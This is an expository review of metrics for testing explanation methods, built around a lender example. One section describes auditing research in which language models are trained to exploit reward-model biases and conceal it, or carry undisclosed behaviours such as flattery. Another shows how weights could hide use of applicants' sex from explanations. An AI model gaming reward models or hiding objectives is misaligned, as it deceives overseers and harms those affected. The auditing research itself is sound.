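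Binder and colleagues go further and say that scrambling seems unrelated to any use of a well-trained model in deployment, whereas changing the input tests explanations of the model in use. Their claim is close to the distinction between ex-situ and in-situ metrics, but slightly too strong. A bank can scramble a copy of its own network and test it on its own applicants. It learns something about the explanations it gives out if they stay the same after scrambling, but very little if they change.

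### Repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two modifications of the weight test, or model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). They first described both modifications in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). Smooth MPRT averages results over many slightly altered copies of the input to reduce the effect of random noise in the heatmaps. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity index. It scrambles the whole network at once and measures whether the explanation becomes more complex, on the reasoning that a random network has no clear pattern to explain.

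They report that both versions gave more reliable results than the original. Efficient MPRT also seems to handle the program that returns pure noise, since that program's output would be equally complex before and after the scrambling, so its complexity would not rise. Efficient MPRT also randomizes the whole network, so intact lower layers are no longer a problem.

But both versions can only show that an explanation responds to the model. With entropy as the measure of complexity, explanation A and explanation B both start at 0.50. After the scrambling in the lender example, the correct attributions (−2, 3, 0.5) and the faulty ones (3, −2, 0.5) both have an entropy of 0.92, so the faulty program passes the repaired test as easily as the correct one. Complexity also may not rise, because a trained model that relies on many features can have a more complex explanation than a random model that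 happens to give most of its weight to a single feature.

### Changing the weights but not the predictions

In the remaining tests, the evaluator changes a model while keeping its predictions the same, or nearly the same, and checks whether the explanations change. Dembinsky and colleagues describe one by Kindermans and colleagues (2019) that shifts the inputs by a fixed amount and adjusts the model to compensate. Suppose the lender adds 1 to every entry in the x1 column, and the model becomes 4·x1 + x3 − 4. The applicant with values (1, 1, 1) now has (2, 1, 1) and still scores 5.

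The gradient is still (4, 0, 1), but multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's value now gives (8, 0, 1), even though the applicant and the decision are the same. This happens because the x1 column now records no income as 1 instead of 0, so the baseline for x1 should also be 1. Measuring from that baseline gives 4·(2 − 1) = 4, as before. A poor result in this test can therefore come from a careless choice of baseline instead of a fault in the method.

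Other researchers deliberately change the weights to manipulate the explanations, and four papers in the review, from 2019 and 2020, propose versions of this test. In a targeted attack, the evaluator adjusts the weights until the explanations resemble a chosen target, such as a heatmap that highlights a harmless part of the picture. In an untargeted attack, the evaluator tries to change the explanations by a large amount in any direction. In both cases, the evaluator limits how much the predictions may change, then measures how close the explanations came to the target or how far they moved from the originals. A more successful attack means that the explanation method is less robust.

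The lender's duplicate column makes such an attack easy. For any number t, the model

(4 − t)·x1 + t·x2 + x3

gives every real applicant the same score as f. Multiplying coefficients by values gives the applicant who scored 5 the attributions (4 − t, t, 1). When t is 0 this is explanation A, and when t is 4 it is explanation B. A developer can move gradually from one to the other without changing a single decision.

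This matters if x1 is something the lender is not allowed to use, such as an applicant's sex, and x2 is a code that always matches it. The lender can remove sex from its explanations by moving the weight to x2, and continue to discriminate exactly as before. An auditor would need to know that the two columns match, which the explanation does not show.

The explanation method is less clearly at fault. Explanation B is false of f, but it is true of the model with t equal to 4, which uses x2 and not x1. A method that is true to the model should report that difference. The alternative that Chen and colleagues considered, which estimates missing features from the known ones, gives (2, 2, 1) for every value of t. This makes it fully robust to this attack but also unable to show which column the deployed model uses.

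## What do benchmarks with known answers establish?

The remaining ex-situ metrics, at level V, compare explanations with an answer that the evaluator knows in advance. They test fidelity only to the extent that this answer is true of the model being explained. When it is, they seem to be the most direct test, since fidelity is hard to check without a known answer.

### Three sources of an answer

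Evaluators get their answers from models they can read, from artificial data or from people. The paper counts below come from Dembinsky and colleagues.

| Source | Papers | What the evaluator compares explanations with | What must hold for the answer to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | 12 | The model's coefficients, rules or hand-set weights | The evaluator translates these into attributions in the right way |
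| Artificial data | 50 | The rule that generated the labels | The model learned that rule and no other |
| Human annotation | 69 | The features that people marked as reasons | The model uses the same features as people |

In the lender example, reading the model shows which explanation is true. The coefficient of x2 is 0, so explanation A is true and explanation B is false. Most deployed models cannot be read this way.

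Suppose instead that an evaluator generates artificial records in which the outcome is 4·x1 + x3 and x2 is a copy of x1. The answer key is then A. But a network trained on these records could just as well learn 4·x2 + x3. B would be the true explanation of that network, and the evaluator would mark it wrong by the key.

If the evaluator asks loan officers for the answer, they will describe how they think about credit. They will probably say "income" and may not care which column it comes from.

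### Readable models still need a definition

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) presents a public benchmark for six attribution methods. Some of its tests use logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. These are the scores on a home-equity credit dataset, averaged over 1,000 cases.

| Method | Rank correlation with the answer | Share of top features in common |
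|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 |
| Random numbers | 0.002 | 0.149 |

The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so the gradient's perfect score means that the answer key ranks features by their coefficients. SHAP also takes each applicant's values into account, so scoring little better than chance here may not mean that it is bad at finding the top features. For example, if one of the lender's applicants has very little income, SHAP can correctly rank x3 above x1 but lose marks because x1 has the larger coefficient.

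Integrated gradients normally multiplies by the input as well, so its perfect score suggests that the benchmark used a version without that step. A bank that rejected SHAP because of this table would be rejecting it for computing a different quantity from the coefficients in the answer key. Those coefficients are also the same for every applicant, which AXE's designers object to.

Some researchers build both the data and the network, so they know what the network computes. *AttributionLab* (2023) takes this approach and recommends it as a laboratory check before anyone deploys an attribution method. It acknowledges that its settings may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

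### Questions about coloured shapes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a larger network and more realistic pictures. Their computer-generated scenes show 3 to 10 objects on a grey surface, and the network answers questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere has. The program that writes each question also identifies the object the question is about, so the researchers know which pixels should matter. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions with one relevant object each, and 100,000 complex questions. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

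The researchers scored heatmaps in two ways:

mass accuracy = (attribution inside the relevant object) / (attribution in the whole picture)

rank accuracy = (top K pixels that lie inside the object) / K,

where K is the number of pixels in the object. These are average scores for the simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column counts attribution on any object in the picture.

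| Method | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The last column relies on the weakest assumption. The grey surface is the same in every picture, so apart from the objects' shadows it contains no information the network can use. Grad-CAM still placed about two thirds of its attribution there, partly because it computes a coarse heatmap and stretches it to the size of the picture. For large objects, its mass accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.29.

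LRP's lead over integrated gradients depends on the stronger assumption that only the object in question should matter. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network also has to rule out the other objects, so some attribution on them may be correct.

Arras and colleagues checked this assumption with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. The scores hardly changed (0.87 for LRP, 0.70 for integrated gradients), and the researchers concluded that the network mainly uses the object a question is about, whatever the type of question. This reasoning is partly circular, since it uses the heatmaps under evaluation as evidence of which parts of the image the network uses. Recolouring the object and running the network again would have been a more direct check.

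The researchers also tuned each method on the benchmark and reported its best version. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline but only 0.27 with the usual black one. Someone explaining a deployed model has no known answers to tune on, so they should expect worse results. Samek, one of the researchers, had also helped invent LRP, the method that performed best.

The ranking contradicts the results of tests that alter the model. Guided backpropagation ranked high but failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, while Grad-CAM passed those tests but ranked last. Integrated gradients also ranked among the best methods, although it did worse than random removal in the retraining test. Arras and colleagues fairly criticise the other tests for using altered models or data, but their own result covers only one 12-layer network and one kind of task.

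### Another route to the right label

In a known-answer benchmark based on artificial data, a model can label the data correctly without following the rule the designer had in mind. Comparing its explanations with that rule is then a mistake. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raised this objection about graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

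One common benchmark adds "houses", squares with a triangle on top, to a random graph and scores explanations on whether they identify the whole house. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the smaller shapes, squares and triangles, also lead to the right prediction. An explanation that identifies only the triangle may therefore correctly describe what the network used and still get a lower score.

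*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes two more related problems. A network may predict poorly and never have learned the rule, and some answers are so easy that a random choice of node or link can find them. The paper offers new datasets designed to avoid these problems. Eight leading methods failed on them when the correct explanation was a large part of the graph.

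According to Dembinsky and colleagues, the central assumption of these benchmarks is that a model that predicts accurately uses the intended reasoning. They repeat a recommendation to use only cases the model predicts correctly and confidently. This addresses poor predictors, but not models that reach the right answer through other reasoning. For example, the model 4·x2 + x3 is right about every record in the lender's data, so no measure of its accuracy could show that it ignores x1.

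In one image benchmark from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, every dog and bird appeared on a background that matched its class, and the researchers expected correct explanations to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, that it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both. So nobody can say in advance whether an explanation should highlight the animal, the background, or both.

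They raise a similar objection to Yang and Kim (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. That benchmark includes networks that classify backgrounds, and Yang and Kim expect a foreground object to get a high attribution if it usually appears with a particular background. But the network could classify the image from the background alone. Yang and Kim also compare attributions between pairs of models, which is safer because it requires knowing only which model relies on a feature more.

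*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) provides some reassurance about how much alternative routes distort known-answer scores in practice. It compared these scores on three datasets, including the one with the houses, with a test that needs no answer key. The test checks whether the part of the graph named in an explanation is enough to preserve the prediction, and whether the prediction changes when that part is removed. The two kinds of score were strongly correlated, so a designer's key can rank methods sensibly even if it is wrong about some individual explanations.

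### Forcing the model to use a planted feature

The best reply to the objection is to make the alternative routes useless. Zhou and colleagues do this by spoiling the original labels:

1. Take pictures from two classes. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter the pictures according to their new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to one class.
3. Train a network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on others prepared in the same way.
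4. If the accuracy is clearly higher than both r and 1 − r, the network must be using the alteration. Measure how much of the attribution falls on the altered area.

When r = 0.5, the new labels are independent of what the pictures originally showed, so a network that ignores the watermark will be right at most half the time on average. Its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on a couple of hundred pictures is practically zero.

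A network may also recognise the second class by the absence of a watermark, so Zhou and colleagues also count attribution to the place where the watermark would have been as correct. They point out that earlier benchmarks often did not account for this and could penalise correct explanations.

Researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species in pictures altered with watermarks, blurring, noise, or changes of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Correct explanations should have placed nearly all their attribution on the altered area, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on altered areas that covered 40% of the picture. The methods usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also detected conspicuous watermarks better than faint ones, although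 people most need explanations for flaws they cannot see.

When r is above 0.5, the original picture is informative again and the correct answer becomes a range. Zhou and colleagues calculate it from Shapley values, which here divide the credit for the network's accuracy between the planted alteration and the rest of the picture. For a perfect network,

share of the alteration ≥ 1.5 − r.

With r = 0.8, the alteration should get at least 70% of the credit, but many heatmaps fell outside that range. This result is weaker than the one for r = 0.5, because a method that explains single predictions does not have to divide up credit for accuracy across a dataset.

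The researchers also tested attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in some language networks. People often read these weights as explanations. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The network had already mixed information from neighbouring words before it computed the attention weights, which may explain why the articles did not receive more.

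Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did better. Most picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of a review matched the label, some models also selected articles from the other half, suggesting a reason that the classifier did not use.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone interprets a real model. The developer trains a model that is certain to use a known feature, such as a watermark, and checks whether the chosen method highlights it. If the method misses the feature, the developer has good reason not to rely on it for similar features. Success is weaker evidence, because the real model may have a very different flaw.

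### Independent features

OpenXAI uses a different method to prevent a model from predicting labels with unintended features. Its data generator creates several well-separated clusters of records and, for each cluster, randomly chooses which features affect the label and how strongly. Features are independent within a cluster, so a model cannot substitute one for another. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the intended explanation.

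This guarantee applies best to small changes within a cluster. A model also has to identify a record's cluster, and it can do so using features that don't affect the label within that cluster. An explanation that compares the record with a distant baseline may therefore be right to assign these features some importance.

Benchmarks with independent features also leave out correlated features, the case where explanations are hardest to judge. A method could do very well on these benchmarks and still confuse the lender's two income columns.

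### Removing parts of a bird

The third reply is to keep the redundancy and intervene to check what the model uses. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A computer can redraw any bird without one of its parts. The researchers included birds with missing parts among the 50,000 training pictures and accepted every species that matched the remaining parts as a correct label. A bird without a beak is therefore a familiar input for the network, unlike a photograph with a grey patch.

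To find out how much a part matters, the evaluator removes it and records how far the network's score for the species falls. The benchmark then compares the ranking of these falls with the ranking in the explanation:

single-deletion score = 1/2 + (average rank correlation)/2.

A perfect ranking scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0.5. The known answer comes from the network's own behaviour, so it remains valid even if the network solves the task in an unexpected way.

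Another score in the benchmark does not use intervention. Several sets of parts may each be enough to identify a species, and this score compares the explanation with the one it matches best. This avoids penalising an explanation for describing another way to identify the species. But without intervention, the score also gives full marks to an explanation that names a sufficient set the network does not use. For the lender, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} are both sufficient, so A and B would both get full marks. Deleting one column at a time distinguishes them, because removing x1 changes the lender's score and removing x2 does not.

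Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet, a network, got the best overall score. It processes small patches of a picture separately and adds up the results, which makes its heatmaps closer to what it computes. Every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance, even those that identified well which parts mattered. The methods' order by score also changed from one network to another.

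The methods' weakness in ranking may come partly from the single-deletion score, which treats each part as if it acted alone. The researchers acknowledge that a real network need not work that way. As in other deletion tests, parts that can stand in for each other all seem unimportant, and training on birds with missing parts probably makes a network more likely to treat parts as interchangeable. The answers are still correct about what happens when one part is removed, but they describe a network trained on incomplete birds. A network trained only on complete ones might behave differently.

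The cartoon birds also allow checks that would otherwise require people. ProtoPNet is a network whose explanations match patches of a picture to patches from its training data. Of 1,000 such patches, only 510 shared a bird part with their supposed match, and about a quarter contained no bird part. A study with human participants had reached a similar conclusion about ProtoPNet's matches on real pictures, which is some evidence that findings from cartoon birds can carry over to real pictures.

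### When people supply the answer

Human annotation is the most common source of known answers and the weakest for testing fidelity. Some researchers ask people to mark the words or regions that justify a label. Others reuse outlines or boxes drawn for another purpose, such as training software to locate objects.

Arras and colleagues cite image networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that falsely detected a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Suppose such a network takes 80% of its evidence for "cow" from the grass. A perfectly faithful heatmap then places only 20% of its attribution inside the box around the cow, and a heatmap that wrongly highlights the animal scores much better. Choosing a method by this measure would favour the one that hides the network's fault. Always pointing to the centre of the picture can also score well, since photographers tend to put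 their subject in the middle.

Annotations are still useful for testing whether explanations match what people expect. They can also support a test of fidelity if the evaluator first checks that the model depends on the marked region, for example by replacing the grass and leaving the cow. The evidence of what the model depends on then comes from the intervention, and the annotation only suggests where to intervene.

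### Language models with known circuits

Researchers who study language models face the same problem when they try to find a circuit, the set of internal components that carries out a task. Until recently, they mostly tested their tools on circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand, and those circuits could be wrong or incomplete.

*InterpBench* (2024), by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, provides small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, that contain circuits known in advance. The researchers write an algorithm and assign each of its steps to a component of the network. They repeatedly copy a component's activity from one input to another and train the network to respond as the algorithm would if the value of the corresponding step were copied in the same way. They also swap the activity of components outside the circuit and train the network not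 to change its answer, which keeps it from using those components to compute the answer.

This guarantees more than labels alone can, because it constrains how the network reaches its answer. However, training these networks imposes a constraint that ordinary training does not. A normal language model may spread a task over many components, including backups, and a tool that can find a neatly assigned circuit might miss some of them.

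*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses five models. Only one, taken from InterpBench, has a circuit known in advance. The other four are ordinary language models. For these, the evaluator keeps the components that a tool selects, replaces the activity of the rest, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. This tests whether the selected components are enough for the task without requiring a known circuit.

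A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as whether an addition carries a one. The best method was supervised and learned from examples of the quantity. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that represents a network's activity as a long list of features, did no better than the network's raw neurons. That result is evidence against using these features to locate an already defined quantity. It is weaker evidence about their use in exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

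### Planted hidden behaviours

Other researchers plant a behaviour instead of a circuit. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. They gave it documents describing made-up biases of these graders, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit the biases and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

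Three teams found the hidden objective. They could examine the model's internals and its training data, and their techniques included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The experiment shows that an audit of this kind can succeed, but not how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the successful teams could also search the documents used to plant the behaviour.

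*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, makes such comparisons more systematic. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, which the model does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only generate varied prompts and collect the replies. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the agent reach the right conclusion.

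The designers of these tests know what they trained the model to do, and they can confirm by prompting that it does it. This answers the alternative-route objection for behaviour. The designers still do not know which internal components produce the behaviour, so the tests can measure whether a tool leads an investigator to the right description, but not whether the tool's account of the mechanism is correct.

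Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of specially trained models with that of the original models on the first few words of unrelated text. The difference alone revealed the subject of the special training, and adding it to a model's activity made the model write text resembling the training material. Mixing ordinary text into the special training largely removed these traces.

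AuditBench also supports this, since the agent found behaviours planted through documents more easily than those planted through example conversations. A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on how the behaviour was planted. A flaw that develops throughout a model's training, alongside everything else it learns, may not leave such a concentrated trace.

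## Which metrics do not fit the division?

Level V tests are ex-situ because they usually need special data or a special model. But some banks use models that people can read, and a hospital can ask its own radiologists to annotate its scans. In both cases an evaluator can test the explanations that users receive without altering anything. Several other metrics on the review's list are also classed as one type but share important properties with the other.

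### Level V tests inside a deployment

If the lender uses f = 4·x1 + x3, it can check every applicant's explanation by multiplying the coefficients by the applicant's values. For an applicant with values (2, 2, 1), the correct attributions are (8, 0, 1). This check tests that applicant's explanation more conclusively than any in-situ metric, although it belongs to level V.

Dembinsky and colleagues do not apply fidelity to readable models, because there is no black box to compare the explanation with. That makes sense when the model serves as its own explanation. But a lender's software may run the same attribution method on every model, and the method can be wrong about a readable model too.

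Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) made such a check on a single case in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. They trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists wrote a given part of the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript, and then used LIME to explain one of the tree's wrong answers. Because they could read the tree's rules, they knew which features had led to that answer. LIME ranked those features at the top and correctly showed which counted for the answer and which against.

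Next they replaced three randomly chosen features with an extreme value before running LIME. One of the three was important for this answer, and LIME's explanation became incorrect, especially about which features counted for and against the answer. Yet R², LIME's own measure of fit, rose from 0.13 to 0.39. R² is a level II metric, so here an in-situ score was higher for the worse explanation, and the error was found with a level V check.

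Annotations can be just as local. Suppose a radiologist marks 100 pixels of a scan as a tumour, and the heatmap highlights 150 pixels, 50 of them inside the marked area. A common score divides the overlap by the total area that either of them covers:

50 / (100 + 150 − 50) = 0.25.

The score describes one heatmap, for a scan that the hospital's own model assessed. It still mainly measures plausibility. The review groups human annotations with artificial data, but only the annotations can come from a deployment in this way.

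### Retraining to check influential examples

Some methods explain a prediction by naming the training examples that influenced it most. Such an explanation implies that the model would have treated the case differently if it had been trained without those examples. The direct way to check this is to train a model without them.

Dembinsky and colleagues describe two versions of this test. Guo and colleagues (2020) remove the named examples, retrain, and measure how much the loss, or prediction error, changes for the explained case. Krishnan and Wu (2017) keep the named examples and randomly flip the labels of the rest. If the named examples contain everything relevant, the prediction for the explained case should stay stable.

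To illustrate the first version, suppose a simple model predicts an applicant's repayment score by averaging the scores of three similar past applicants, 2, 2 and 8. The applicant's actual score turns out to be 5.

| Past scores used | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 2, 8 | 5 | 0 |

Removing the 8 makes the prediction worse and removing a 2 makes it better, so the 8 helped the prediction and the 2 hurt it. An explanation that identifies the 8 as the most influential record is correct.

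The review places this test at level IV with ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model. In ROAR, the retrained model is poor evidence about the explanation, because a feature attribution describes how one fixed model uses its features. In this test, however, the explanation describes the difference between the old and new models. The evaluator also measures the effect on the explained case, whereas ROAR measures accuracy over a whole test set.

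A change after one round of retraining may be due to chance, because two networks trained on the same data can differ if they start from different random weights. An evaluator should retrain several times and compare the results with those from removing the same number of random examples. Even then, the test measures what the training procedure tends to produce, which is slightly different from how the deployed network came about. Krishnan and Wu's version of the test is even further from the deployed model because most of its training labels are random.

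### Agreement across models

A group of metrics from four papers raises the opposite problem. The evaluator trains further models on the same data and uses them to judge explanations of the original model. Dembinsky and colleagues place this group at level I, which is supposed to involve only the explanation and the raw input. It has several versions:

- Compare the explanations that different models receive for the same input.
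- Remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, and see how a second model responds.
- Accept a counterfactual only if it changes the decision of both models.
- Make small changes to the original model's weights, and count the counterfactuals that remain valid for every resulting model.

The first version fits level I if the explanations already exist. The last version fits level IV because it alters the model's weights, which is how the review defines that level.

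Using another model does not in itself make a metric ex-situ. Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), for example, use autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild their inputs, to check whether a counterfactual looks realistic. They train one on each class and calculate

(rebuilding error, new class) / (rebuilding error, original class + a small constant).

A low value means that the counterfactual resembles members of its new class. The autoencoders only measure this resemblance, and the conclusion is about the counterfactual. When an evaluator compares explanations across models, the result also depends on how the other models reason.

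Suppose the lender trains a second model, 4·x2 + x3. The metric would favour a method that gives (2, 2, 1) for both models over one that correctly produces explanation A for the first and explanation B for the second.

Dembinsky and colleagues share this concern. Robnik-Sikonja and Bohanec counted similar explanations across models as a desirable property, but the reviewers leave it out of their definition of consistency, citing evidence from Anders and colleagues (2020) that two models with the same predictions can have radically different inner workings. The reviewers keep the metric in their list but warn that high or low agreement does not always reflect an explanation's quality. The principle of model relativism, which Rawal and colleagues defend, also counts against rewarding agreement.

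Agreement is more useful for counterfactuals. For the applicant who scored 5, the altered application (0, 1, 1) would be refused under the first model but not the second, while (0, 0, 1) would be refused under both. Small changes to the weights can matter too. The application (0.4, 1, 1) scores 2.6, just below the threshold of 3, but if the coefficient of x3 rises from 1 to 1.5, it scores 3.1 and the lender approves it. An applicant has good reason to care about this if they want advice that will still hold after the lender's next update, but not if they only want to know why the present model made its decision.

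### Scores that do not describe one explanation

Running time is a level II metric, with 34 papers. Evaluators usually time a method on a particular model and particular hardware, so a bank can learn whether an applicant will have to wait for an explanation. The score describes the method in that deployment, not the quality of its explanations, because a program that produces B may be as fast as one that produces A. Some researchers instead calculate how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. This calculation requires no deployed model, yet the review puts it in the same group.

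Coverage, a level I metric, is the share of inputs for which a method can give a valid explanation, so it too has little meaning for a single applicant. One version for methods like LIME counts an explanation as valid only if enough of the artificial inputs fall into the relevant class. The evaluator has to run the model to check this, so this version does not belong at level I.

Two metrics based on mutual information appear to be in each other's category. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use X for the original input, Z for the simplified features used in an explanation, and Y for the target. Low mutual information between X and Z, written I(X; Z), means the features are simpler than the input, while high I(Z; Y) means the features retain what matters for the target.

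The review places the output metric, I(Z; Y), at level I and the input metric, I(X; Z), at level II. By its own definitions, the levels should be reversed, because only the output metric uses the model's output. The output metric's placement is partly justified because the original paper defines Y as target values, "e.g. class labels", which an evaluator can take from a dataset without running the model. But in the experiment with the copyists, Y was the tree's predictions, and the review's formula also uses the model's output. Nothing similar explains why the input metric is at level II.

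Correcting the exchange would not change whether either metric counts as in-situ, and levels I and II would still have 13 groups each. But it would make the pattern clearer, because all five parsimony groups would be at level I, and the only level I group still listed directly under fidelity would be the one that checks whether suggested changes are feasible.

Both metrics also need many records, because a single record with a fixed input, features and output leaves no uncertainty to reduce. In the copyist experiment, the estimate of I(Z; Y) was 0.49 with the original features and 0.51 after the random replacements. The replacements cannot have added information about the predictions, so the small rise must be an estimation error. On average, the altered features still contained enough information about the tree's predictions, but the passage the researchers were explaining was an exception.

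### Three questions behind one line

The division between in-situ and ex-situ joins three questions that the review does not treat separately:

- What does the evaluator alter?
- Does the score describe one explanation or an average over many?
- Which model is the conclusion about?

The deletion test and ROAR differ on all three, which makes a single line seem natural. The hard cases combine the answers differently.

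| Metric | Level in the review | What the evaluator alters | What the score describes | Which model the conclusion is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | III | The input | One explanation | The deployed model |
| ROAR | IV | The training data and the model | An average | The retrained models |
| Comparison with a readable deployed model | V | Nothing | One explanation | The deployed model |
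| Annotation of a deployment's own inputs | V | Nothing | One explanation | None, since the standard is what people expect |
| Retraining without influential examples | IV | The training data and the model | One explanation | The deployed model, through its training |
| Agreement across models | I | The model, by training others or changing weights | One explanation or an average | Models trained on the same data |
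| Running time | II | Nothing | The method | The deployed model, on given hardware |
| Mutual information with the output | I | Nothing | An average | The deployed model |

An average does not have to be about a method in general. Rawal and colleagues write the overall score of a method as

Q = [q(x1, m, e1) + ... + q(xν, m, eν)] / ν,

where x1 to xν are here whole records, e1 to eν are their explanations, m is the model, and q scores one explanation. The records change from term to term, but the model stays the same. A bank that calculates Q for its own model and applicants learns about its own deployment. If 99 explanations score 1 and one scores 0, Q is 0.99, which is accurate about the bank's explanations as a whole and no help to the applicant with the bad one.

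Evaluators can average in-situ scores in this way, so readers cannot tell from the label "in-situ" alone whether a reported score applies to one person's explanation.

### What the levels can still do

The reviewers can reasonably defend the division, since they describe contextuality as a technical property (how a metric interacts with a model or explanation) and call the shift from in-situ to ex-situ gradual. On this reading, the levels record what an evaluator needs and does, and we should expect a few metrics near the boundary to be hard to place. The main problem is their further claim that only in-situ metrics can be used to judge the quality of explanations in a deployment. Comparing an explanation with a readable deployed model is a clear counterexample.

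Some of the misfits also result from how the review groups metrics. A group can have several qualities and several types of explanation, but only one level. Versions of a metric that place very different demands on the evaluator therefore end up together, as with agreement across models. Splitting such groups would resolve these misfits.

The reviewers also designed the scheme so that others can add metrics, levels and other categories. A sixth level, for tests that use additional models, would fit cross-model agreement better than the existing levels do. But that level would not separate ROAR from the check on influential examples, because the evaluator removes data and retrains in both. Adding labels to the existing scheme for what the score describes and which model the conclusion is about would separate them.

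The single line remains useful for planning. An evaluator with a finished model, no budget for retraining and no reference explanations can start with levels I to III. The line also works fairly well for fidelity tests of feature attributions on models that nobody can read, where retraining and artificial data usually lead to conclusions about other models. It works badly for deciding which evidence to accept, because a lender that ruled out every ex-situ test would never compare its explanations with the coefficients of its own model.

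## Do benchmark results carry over to a particular deployment?

A bank that is choosing an explanation method will find plenty of benchmark results, but probably none for its own model. If Dembinsky and colleagues are right that only in-situ metrics inform about explanations in a deployment, the bank can ignore every result from an ex-situ test. They do not spell out their reasoning, but their definitions suggest this argument:

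1. Fidelity is a relation between one explanation, one model and one input.
2. An ex-situ test uses another model or special data.
3. A relation that holds for another model or other data need not hold for the deployed model and its inputs.
4. Therefore an ex-situ test does not inform anyone about the fidelity of an explanation in use.

### Do the premises support the conclusion?

The premise about fidelity holds. Explanation A accurately describes the lender's model, 4·x1 + x3, but not 4·x2 + x3, even though the two models give every real applicant the same score.

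The premise is true of most ex-situ tests, but not of one in which a lender compares explanations with the coefficients of its own readable model.

A benchmark result need not hold elsewhere. A program might compute attributions correctly except when two columns are identical, in which case it gives all the credit to the second. It would make no mistakes on benchmark data with independent features, but on the lender's records it would produce the false explanation B for everyone.

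But the conclusion does not follow, because a result can make a similar result elsewhere more likely without guaranteeing it. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that most ex-situ tests provide indirect evidence about a deployment. Applying their results there requires assuming that the method behaves similarly in both places. An in-situ test of the bank's own explanations doesn't need that assumption, though it may need others, such as what to substitute for a missing feature.

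If only in-situ tests provide evidence about explanations in the bank's deployment, the bank should discard the benchmarks. But if benchmarks provide indirect evidence, it should use them and look for signs that its own case is different.

### Benchmarks as laboratory evidence

Doctors routinely rely on indirect evidence of this kind. A laboratory measures a new blood test's error rates on samples from people whose diagnosis is already certain, and doctors then use those rates to interpret other patients' results. The test may be wrong about a particular patient, but doctors would make worse decisions if they ignored the error rates.

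The comparison with medical tests makes explanation methods look somewhat better than they are. Doctors often know which differences between patients can make a test unreliable, such as pregnancy or another illness, but researchers know much less about which differences between models do the same to an explanation method.

Some failures carry over better than successes. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's heatmaps stayed the same after all of a network's weights were scrambled. Part of the cause must lie in the algorithm, which the bank would also be running. A program that returned (0, 4, 1) for every model would be right about a lender that used 4·x2 + x3, but only by luck. A method that ignores the weights is therefore suspect in any deployment. It is harder to show that a method does ignore them, since Yona and Greenfeld found tasks on which guided backpropagation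 responded to what the network had learned.

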